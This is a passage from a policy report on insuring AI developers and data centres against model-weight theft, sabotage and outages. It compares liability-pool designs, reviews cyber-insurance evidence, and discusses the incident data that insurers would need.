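A single insurer is unlikely to cover losses of several billion dollars from such an uncertain risk. AIUC's founders want private cover above $10 billion with a government backstop, and several designs could provide something similar. The table uses the current American limits for nuclear accidents and terrorism, and illustrative sums for the other two designs.

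| Design | Who would pay | Up to what sum | Effect on care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry pool | All member developers | $4 billion, if eight members each promise $500 million | Members have a reason to inspect one another |
| Price-Anderson model | The operator's insurer, then every operator | About $16 billion for a nuclear accident | Strong up to the limit, weak above it |
| Terrorism insurance model | Insurers first, then mostly the government | $100 billion a year across all insurers | Depends on how much insurers keep |
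| Agreed-value policy | Private insurers | The agreed value, such as $1 billion | Poor if the value is too high |

**Industry pool.** Trout recommends a mutual, a non-profit insurer that its policyholders own. Developers would pay premiums based on their risks, and the mutual would set rules and fund safety research. Each member would lose money if another were careless. But developers would be unlikely to welcome inspectors who answer to their competitors, so the mutual would need independent staff. The mutual might run out of money if one flaw in a common chip let a thief steal models from several members at once. If developers don't form a mutual, Trout suggests the government could make cover compulsory and require insurers to provide it jointly.

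Under the Price-Anderson Act, the operator of a large American nuclear reactor buys about $500 million of private liability insurance. If an accident costs more, the operators of all such reactors contribute up to about $160 million per reactor. This industry pool provides most of the total cover of about $16 billion. Above that total, the operators owe nothing more and Congress decides what to do, so the government has made no fixed promise to pay.

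This would be difficult to copy for AI because there are so few leading developers, whereas more than 90 reactors share the cost of the nuclear scheme. Five developers paying $160 million each would raise only $800 million. To reach $10 billion, each would have to promise $2 billion. The Act also covers harm to the public rather than the operator's own losses. An AI version could compensate hospitals after an attack with a stolen model, but not the developer for its lost advantage.

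**Terrorism insurance.** After the attacks of September 2001, insurers limited or withdrew terrorism cover, and Congress created a programme under which the government shares the losses. An insurer first pays claims equal to 20% of its yearly premiums in the lines of business covered. The government then pays 80% of the rest, provided total insured losses exceed $200 million. For example, an insurer with $2 billion of such premiums and a $1 billion claim would pay the first $400 million and 20% of the remaining $600 million, or $520 million. The government would pay the other $480 million.

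That leaves the insurer with a good reason to inspect. The policyholder has a weaker incentive to take care, because the Treasury recovers much of its money through surcharges on commercial policies in general, so careful companies help to pay for careless ones. The existing programme would seldom help after a theft of weights. The Treasury has to certify an act of terrorism, and a spy secretly copying weights hardly resembles one. The programme also shares only losses that the insurer's policy already covers.

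A government exercise could help insurers price this cover. Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) describe a yearly exercise in which the Treasury makes insurers estimate their losses from an imagined attack. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a fuel-laden cargo plane into data centres in Virginia while malware disables a large cloud provider. Carpenter and colleagues propose a similar exercise for AI catastrophes. If the scenario were about stolen weights, insurers would have to write down who would claim and for how much, although they wouldn't learn how likely the theft was.

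**Agreed value.** Insurers of paintings and ships often agree on a value with the owner in advance. Doing the same for model weights would avoid an argument over lost profit after a theft. The policy would need a clear test for whether a theft has happened, such as transfer logs or a matching copy found elsewhere, and would need to allow several years for the theft to be discovered.

A developer still has its model after a theft, so a policy that pays $1 billion for a real loss of $300 million would leave it better off. The insured value should therefore fall as the model ages, perhaps from $1 billion by $50 million a month, which would leave $400 million after a year. The developer should also bear a share of each loss, and the insurer should be able to suspend cover if the agreed controls lapse.

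The designs cover different losses, so a sensible arrangement would probably combine them. An agreed-value policy could pay the developer a modest sum, and a pool with some government support could pay outsiders. It makes sense to pay outsiders more because they can't protect the weights themselves.

### What insurers sell in 2026

As of early December 2026, no insurer appears to advertise a policy that pays a developer for the lost value of stolen weights. A broker may have arranged one privately, but nobody has announced it.

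The closest product to sabotage insurance is a cyber policy add-on that AXA XL (2024) launched for companies developing their own generative AI. It covers data poisoning, in which an attacker contaminates the data used to train a model. In its announcement, AXA XL mentions the cost of cleaning up data and the risk of lawsuits, but doesn't say whether it would pay for retraining, or up to what limit. Reed Smith's *Insurers explore new AI coverage options* describes AXA XL as one of the first insurers to offer such cover, and says traditional cyber policies have excluded the risks of developing generative models.

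According to Glitchwire's *Corgi Launches AI Insurance as Model Risk Becomes a Balance Sheet Problem*, the insurer Corgi offers cyber cover for data breaches involving "model theft". The cover might pay only for the usual investigators and lawyers. A buyer would need to see the policy's definition of loss and its limit before relying on it.

Lloyd's new categories for 2027 include one for physical loss of the computers that train and run AI models and one for loss of digital assets such as cryptocurrency, which the owner no longer has after a theft. None is for model weights, which insurers find harder to cover. Fenwick's *The End of ‘Silent AI’?* reports that insurers added AI exclusions to several types of policy ahead of 2026 renewals, so a developer could unknowingly lose cover when it renews.

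## Whether insurers' requirements make facilities safer

AIUC's proposal assumes that an insurer who sets conditions will reduce losses as well as pay for them. Insurance can also increase losses, because a company that doesn't bear the full cost of an accident has less reason to prevent one, a problem economists call moral hazard. For the proposal to work, insurers have to know which controls prevent losses, check that customers have them, and reward careful customers in the price or terms. They also have to keep customers who could buy elsewhere or insure themselves. Insurers have sold cyber cover since the 1990s, so there is some evidence on each of these steps, though hardly any of it comes from AI data centres.

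### Which controls go with fewer claims

For years insurers chose their requirements mostly on expert opinion. *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments*, a 2023 study by the broker Marsh McLennan, compared those opinions with claims. The study matched companies' answers to a security questionnaire with American cyber claims and incident notices from the year ending in November 2021. For each control, it divided the likelihood of an incident among companies without the control by the likelihood among companies with it.

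| Control | Likelihood of an incident without it, compared with having it | Share of companies that had it |
|---|---|---|
| Tools that automatically restore secure settings | 5.6 times | 96% |
| Central management of administrator rights on staff computers | 2.9 times | 35% |
| A target of fixing high-severity flaws within seven days | 2.2 times | 24% |
| Test phishing emails at least once a year | 1.8 times | 89% |
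| Multi-factor authentication for remote logins, administrators and sensitive data | 1.4 times | Not given |

Multi-factor authentication requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone. It was among the three controls that insurers mentioned most, but it did little to prevent incidents unless a company used it everywhere. Companies that required it for administrators had slightly more incidents than those that didn't.

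The top result needs some caution. Only 4% of companies lacked the tools that restore settings, and those companies probably neglected much else. Marsh McLennan tested each control separately, so the study can't show how much of the difference came from the tools themselves. The security data also came from the companies themselves.

In *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (2024), a review of 18 studies, Woods and Seymour found a similar pattern. Both have ties to the cyber insurer Coalition. The measures they ranked highest were exposing fewer systems to attack and fixing known flaws quickly. One study in the review found that MFA cut break-ins to individual Microsoft accounts by 99%, which is hard to reconcile with its weak effect across whole companies. Patchy use may explain part of the difference, and large companies may also face more skilled attackers. Woods and Seymour concluded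 that rules requiring specific controls are unlikely to reduce risk, because results depend so much on how a company applies the controls.

Later figures support this. Marsh McLennan's *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* (2025) reports that each additional 25% of laptops and workstations with intruder-detection software was associated with a 10% lower likelihood of a breach. An insurer should therefore ask a data centre operator what share of its management-plane accounts require multi-factor authentication, instead of whether it uses it at all. Insurers have some evidence about which controls work, but it mainly covers office networks, and nobody has comparable figures for the theft of model weights.

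### Checking what customers say

Most cyber insurers still learn about a customer's security from a form the customer fills in. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) argues that these forms often miss how a company has set up its safeguards. *Does Cyber Insurance Promote Cyber Security Best Practice?* (Adriko and Nurse, 2024) found that insurers' forms leave out many recommended controls, particularly on governance and recovery after an incident.

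Some insurers now scan their customers' systems continuously, which Trout considers real progress. But *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* points out that these scans reach only internet-facing equipment, such as web and mail servers. At a well-run AI data centre, the management plane and the stored weights should not be visible from the internet, so an outside scan would reveal almost nothing about them.

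Insurers can also audit a customer after a claim and refuse to pay if its answers were false. *Post-Incident Audits on Cyber Insurance Discounts* (2019) models when such audits are worthwhile for the insurer. In a simple version, an operator with a $100 million policy saves $1 million a year by lying about a control, and its true chance of a total loss is 2% a year. If the insurer audited every claim and caught every lie, the operator would lose an average of 2% × $100 million, or $2 million a year, in refused claims. Auditing half of all claims would therefore cancel the gain from lying. The threat of an audit has no effect when a theft goes unnoticed, because the operator never makes a claim. Refusing to pay also hurts honest lenders who relied on the policy.

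Pain and Romanosky (2026) report in *Strengthening Cyber Resilience Through Insurance* that policyholders underuse the prevention services in their policies, partly because they fear that what they reveal will raise their premiums. The report also admits that insurers' influence on security is "yet to be fully realised", which carries some weight because it comes from the Geneva Association, whose members are insurers' chief executives. Even so, in the data Pain and Romanosky cite, payouts covered close to 70% of the cost of incidents at small and medium-sized policyholders.

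### How far premiums follow security

Schwarcz and Wolff say insurers base most cyber premiums on a company's revenue and industry, so a company that improves its security often saves little. In *On Cybersecurity Insurance*, security expert Bruce Schneier quotes an earlier paper's similar conclusion that insurers' discounts offer only a "marginal incentive" to invest in security.

Some evidence supports pricing by size. In one study of web-hosting companies that Woods and Seymour reviewed, the number of internet addresses and domains a company managed explained 71% of the variation in network abuse between companies. Dozens of security measures explained only another 3%.

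Small policies also leave little room for discounts. *Post-Incident Audits on Cyber Insurance Discounts* uses a median breach loss of $170,000 and a yearly chance of about 1.5% for information companies. A firewall that costs $2,960 and cuts losses by 80% would save

0.8 × 0.015 × $170,000 = $2,040

a year. The insurer could hand over the whole saving and still not cover the cost of the firewall. The average loss is higher than the median, because a few breaches are enormous, so this understates the benefit. At a data centre with a $100 million policy, a discount could easily exceed the cost of a good control, provided the insurer believed that the control worked.

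Insurers have had more influence by refusing cover than by adjusting prices. After ransomware claims surged in 2019 and 2020, insurers doubled or tripled many premiums and began to turn away companies without certain security controls. *Why cyber insurance companies are requiring businesses to use multi-factor authentication* (DiSabatino, 2022) reports that Canadian insurers were requiring multi-factor authentication by January 2022.

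Many companies did only the minimum to meet insurers' requirements. Scott Stransky of Marsh McLennan told Cybersecurity Dive that many use multi-factor authentication (MFA) on some systems so that they can truthfully say they have it. Others may not have done even that. JD Supra (2022) describes a lawsuit in which the insurer Travelers asked a court to cancel the policy of a manufacturer, International Control Services, after a ransomware attack. Travelers alleged that a form signed by the chief executive was wrong about the company's use of MFA.

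It is unclear whether the requirement reduced attacks. Trout (2025) reports in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that insurers' loss ratios, the share of premiums they pay out in claims, rose sharply in 2020 and 2021 and then returned to earlier levels. But an insurer that pays $60 million in claims on $100 million of premiums can halve its loss ratio by doubling its prices, even if claims stay the same. Trout attributes much of the rise to the pandemic, when staff began working from home, and that pressure also eased. Nobody appears to have published a study that separates these causes.

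Competition limits how much insurers can ask for. Schwarcz and Wolff report that many insurers keep using questionnaires because brokers and clients dislike more intrusive checks, and annoyed clients can go to a competitor.

### Insurers' engineers in mills and power stations

Insurers have a longer and better record with physical hazards. In 1835 Zachariah Allen, a Rhode Island mill owner, asked for a lower premium because he had made his mill safer from fire. His insurer refused, so he and other owners formed a mutual insurer and inspected one another's mills. That mutual grew into FM, whose guidance now covers data centres. Insurers also shaped public rules. CSIS notes that fire underwriters founded the National Fire Protection Association in 1896. Many American local governments have adopted its model codes, and insurers grade how strictly those governments enforce them.

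Nuclear power is the closest comparison to large data centres because it has few sites and rare but enormous losses. American Nuclear Insurers employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and adds surcharges based on the findings. According to Trout, the insurer's ratings broadly agree with the government regulator's reports. But it already insured Three Mile Island when a reactor there partly melted down in 1979. Afterwards, nuclear plant owners set up their own inspection body and a mutual insurer, which covers only members of that body and uses the body's inspections to set premiums.

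Serious incidents at American nuclear plants have since fallen by more than 90%, and Trout gives insurers part of the credit. He also credits insurers' safety engineers with helping to halve workplace injury rates between 1926 and 1945, after new laws had made employers pay for injuries. In both cases governments, machinery and working practices changed at the same time, so how much of the improvement was due to insurers is a matter of judgement.

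Property insurers have advantages that cyber insurers lack. An engineer can see whether a fire wall has a hole in it and can test a sprinkler, and fires, unlike attackers, don't adapt to defences. Owners can hardly overlook a fire, so insurers get reliable data on how often fires happen and what they cost. These advantages apply to a data centre's batteries, cooling and power, but much less to its management plane.

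### The argument that insurers mostly undo their own damage

The law professors Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz made the best-known case against relying on insurers in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022). They accept that insurers restrain careless customers, but argue that this mostly offsets the carelessness that insurance encourages.

A hypothetical data hall has a 1% chance of a serious fire each year without insurance. With full cover and no conditions, the operator becomes careless and the chance rises to 2%. The insurer then requires inspections, which lower it to 1.3%. The insurer can truthfully say that its inspections cut the risk of a serious fire by 35%, but the risk is still higher than it was without insurance.

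Abraham and Schwarcz don't count even deductibles, the part of each loss that the customer pays, as a way that insurance makes customers safer. If an operator takes care because it must pay the first $50 million of any loss, they would say that it is careful because that part of the loss is uninsured. They also doubt that competing insurers will spend much on prevention. An insurer that pays to make a customer safer may lose that customer to a competitor, which can offer a lower price because it didn't pay for the work.

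Trout replies that companies often take too few precautions when uninsured. A company that would go bankrupt after a $1 billion loss has little financial reason to prevent a $10 billion one, and founders tend to be overconfident about rare disasters. If the uninsured data hall had a 2.5% chance of a serious fire, a policy that cut the chance to 1.3% would make the hall safer despite the moral hazard. He expects insurance to help most with catastrophes that harm people other than customers, because ordinary competition does little to prevent those.

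His evidence includes studies of leaking underground fuel tanks. In one, Yin, Kunreuther and White (2011) found that leaks fell by more than 20% after an American state replaced its public clean-up fund with private insurance priced by risk. Because the study compares two kinds of cover, it shows that well-priced insurance does less harm than badly priced insurance, a conclusion Abraham and Schwarcz could accept. It doesn't show whether insured owners take more care than uninsured ones.

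### Replies from supporters of insurance for AI

Trout and colleagues rely more on precedents than on this kind of comparison. Besides fire and electricity, they point to the crash-test institute that American car insurers founded in 1959, and to a 90% fall in deaths per mile driven. Roads, medicine and drink-driving laws also changed over that period, so the institute explains only part of the fall. Their more recent example is Microsoft's promise in late 2023 to cover copyright claims against customers over their use of its AI tools. Competitors made similar promises within months. Smaller sellers have bought insurance so they can do the same, which gives insurers a chance to demand safeguards. The founders concede that insurers still lack good models of the risks from the most advanced AI.

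The Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, has published opposing views on this question. Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI insurers to repeat the failures of cyber insurance and want governments to require incident reports. Trout answers that every new risk starts without data, and that insurers can test AI systems far more cheaply than they can test nuclear plants. He adds that even a crude premium based on size discourages excessive activity. That may be true, but a premium per accelerator would only make a developer build a little less, and would give it no reason to isolate its management plane.

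*Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a 2026 report on the website of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), is more conditional. It predicts that insurers could offer AI cover with limits in the billions by 2030, but only if the industry coordinates on an "insurance stack" of eight parts, including incident data, standards, catastrophe models and continuous monitoring. Rosanes, in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*, describes it as an AIUC study with co-authors from Anthropic and OpenAI. The report covers AI agents rather than data centres. The parts it lists as missing are much like the obstacles sceptics list, and the two sides disagree mainly about whether anyone will build those parts.

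### A few large buyers

Data centres suit insurers in one respect, because an insurer can send engineers to a $10 billion campus but not to every dental practice with a cyber policy. People in the industry told Trout that policies above roughly $100 million get far more attention than small ones.

Splitting the cover among insurers weakens this advantage. An insurer that takes $250 million of a $10 billion programme might bear 2.5% of each loss. If it spends $2 million on an inspection that reduces expected losses by $10 million a year, it saves $250,000 a year and the other insurers save the rest. Inspections therefore make sense only if the insurers share the cost, or if the broker or owner pays for one thorough survey that all of them use.

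The largest technology companies can also decline cover if they dislike an insurer's requirements. They already insure much of their own risk, and they often know more about their firmware than any insurer does. Trout proposes that if a government made cover for catastrophes compulsory, it should bar leading AI developers from meeting the requirement through captives (insurers they own). Until such a rule exists, insurers will have the most influence over operators with a single site and large loans, because their lenders insist on insurance.

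Insurers have little reason to prevent harm that their customers can't be sued for, which may include attacks by criminals using a stolen model. Weil and Arnold (2025) told a Californian working group that insurance without liability probably won't make AI companies pay for the harm they cause. Even where customers can be sued, Schwarcz and Wolff warn that insurers may find it cheaper to protect customers from lawsuits than from attacks. Trout would address this by making developers liable for catastrophes even without proof of negligence, which would leave less to dispute in court.

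### Outages can settle the question, thefts probably can't

An operator notices an outage within seconds and starts to lose money soon afterwards, so it already has good reasons to prevent outages. Insurers can add knowledge from other sites, such as which batteries fail or which maintenance procedures go wrong. Moral hazard is modest as long as policies have waiting periods, because the operator still bears the losses from short outages.

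Researchers could measure the effect fairly quickly. Suppose 200 sites have insurers who require good maintenance and 200 similar sites don't. If one in five sites without the requirements has a serious outage each year, that group will have about 120 outages in three years. If the requirements prevent 30% of outages, the other group will have about 84. Chance alone would produce a gap that large only about once in a hundred such studies. The two groups would have to be similar in other ways, though, because careful operators may choose stricter insurers.

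If 1% of sites had model weights stolen each year, the same study would have to run for 60 years before the group without requirements reached 120 thefts, and longer to reach 120 detected thefts. The attackers and the machines would change many times during the study.

Developers may also underinvest in preventing theft, because they don't bear all the harm and may never discover a theft. So insurers have more room to improve security than uptime, but are much less likely to do it well. Trout notes that insurers struggle with losses that come to light years later and with criminals who adapt. When one site improves its defences, thieves may also turn to a weaker one, so fewer thefts at insured sites wouldn't prove that there were fewer overall.

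Insurers would do better to base security requirements on repeated attempts to steal a dummy model than on insurance claims. A falling success rate would be decent evidence that the requirements help, at least against attackers about as skilled as the testers.

### What incident data operators would have to share

Both sides agree that insurers need better data. CSIS recommends that NIST run a database of AI incidents, modelled on the one American pilots and air traffic controllers use to report mistakes and near misses. Two consortia already pool some data on cyber losses. A useful record for AI data centres would need at least the following.

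| Information | What insurers could learn from it |
|---|---|
| Every participating site and its months in operation, including sites without incidents | How often incidents happen, rather than just how many there were |
| When the incident began and when staff noticed | How long intruders stay hidden, and how many thefts may still be undiscovered |
| Controls in place at the time, and the date and result of each one's last test | Which controls prevent losses |
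| Cause, equipment model and any physical damage | Which defects many sites share, and which policies would pay |
| Hours lost, accelerators affected, training repeated and total cost | How large the losses are |
| Failed attacks and near misses | How often attackers try, since completed thefts are too rare to count |

Operators won't volunteer all this. Pain and Romanosky cite a survey of security leaders in the United States, Britain and Ireland in which 71% said they might not report a data breach. Removing names would offer little protection, because anyone in the industry could identify the owner of 50,000 accelerators that stopped in Texas on a given day. A trusted body would have to hold the full records and publish only totals, perhaps a year late. It would also need a rule on whether insurers may use an operator's own reports to raise its premium, because operators will report less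 if insurers may do so.

The Closed Claims Project, a precedent mentioned in GovAI's report, avoids part of this problem. Since the 1980s, American anaesthetists have studied malpractice claims that insurers had closed. They found that many of the worst injuries came from breathing problems that better monitoring could have caught. Data centre insurers could share their closed claims with researchers in the same way, though few of those claims would involve theft.

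The entry on controls will probably be the hardest to fill in. Schwarcz and Wolff report that the lawyers insurers supply after an incident sometimes don't want anyone to record which controls were missing, because a court might see the record. A law could keep the shared report out of court while leaving the operator's original logs available as evidence. Researchers could then learn which controls had failed, and people harmed by the incident could still prove negligence.
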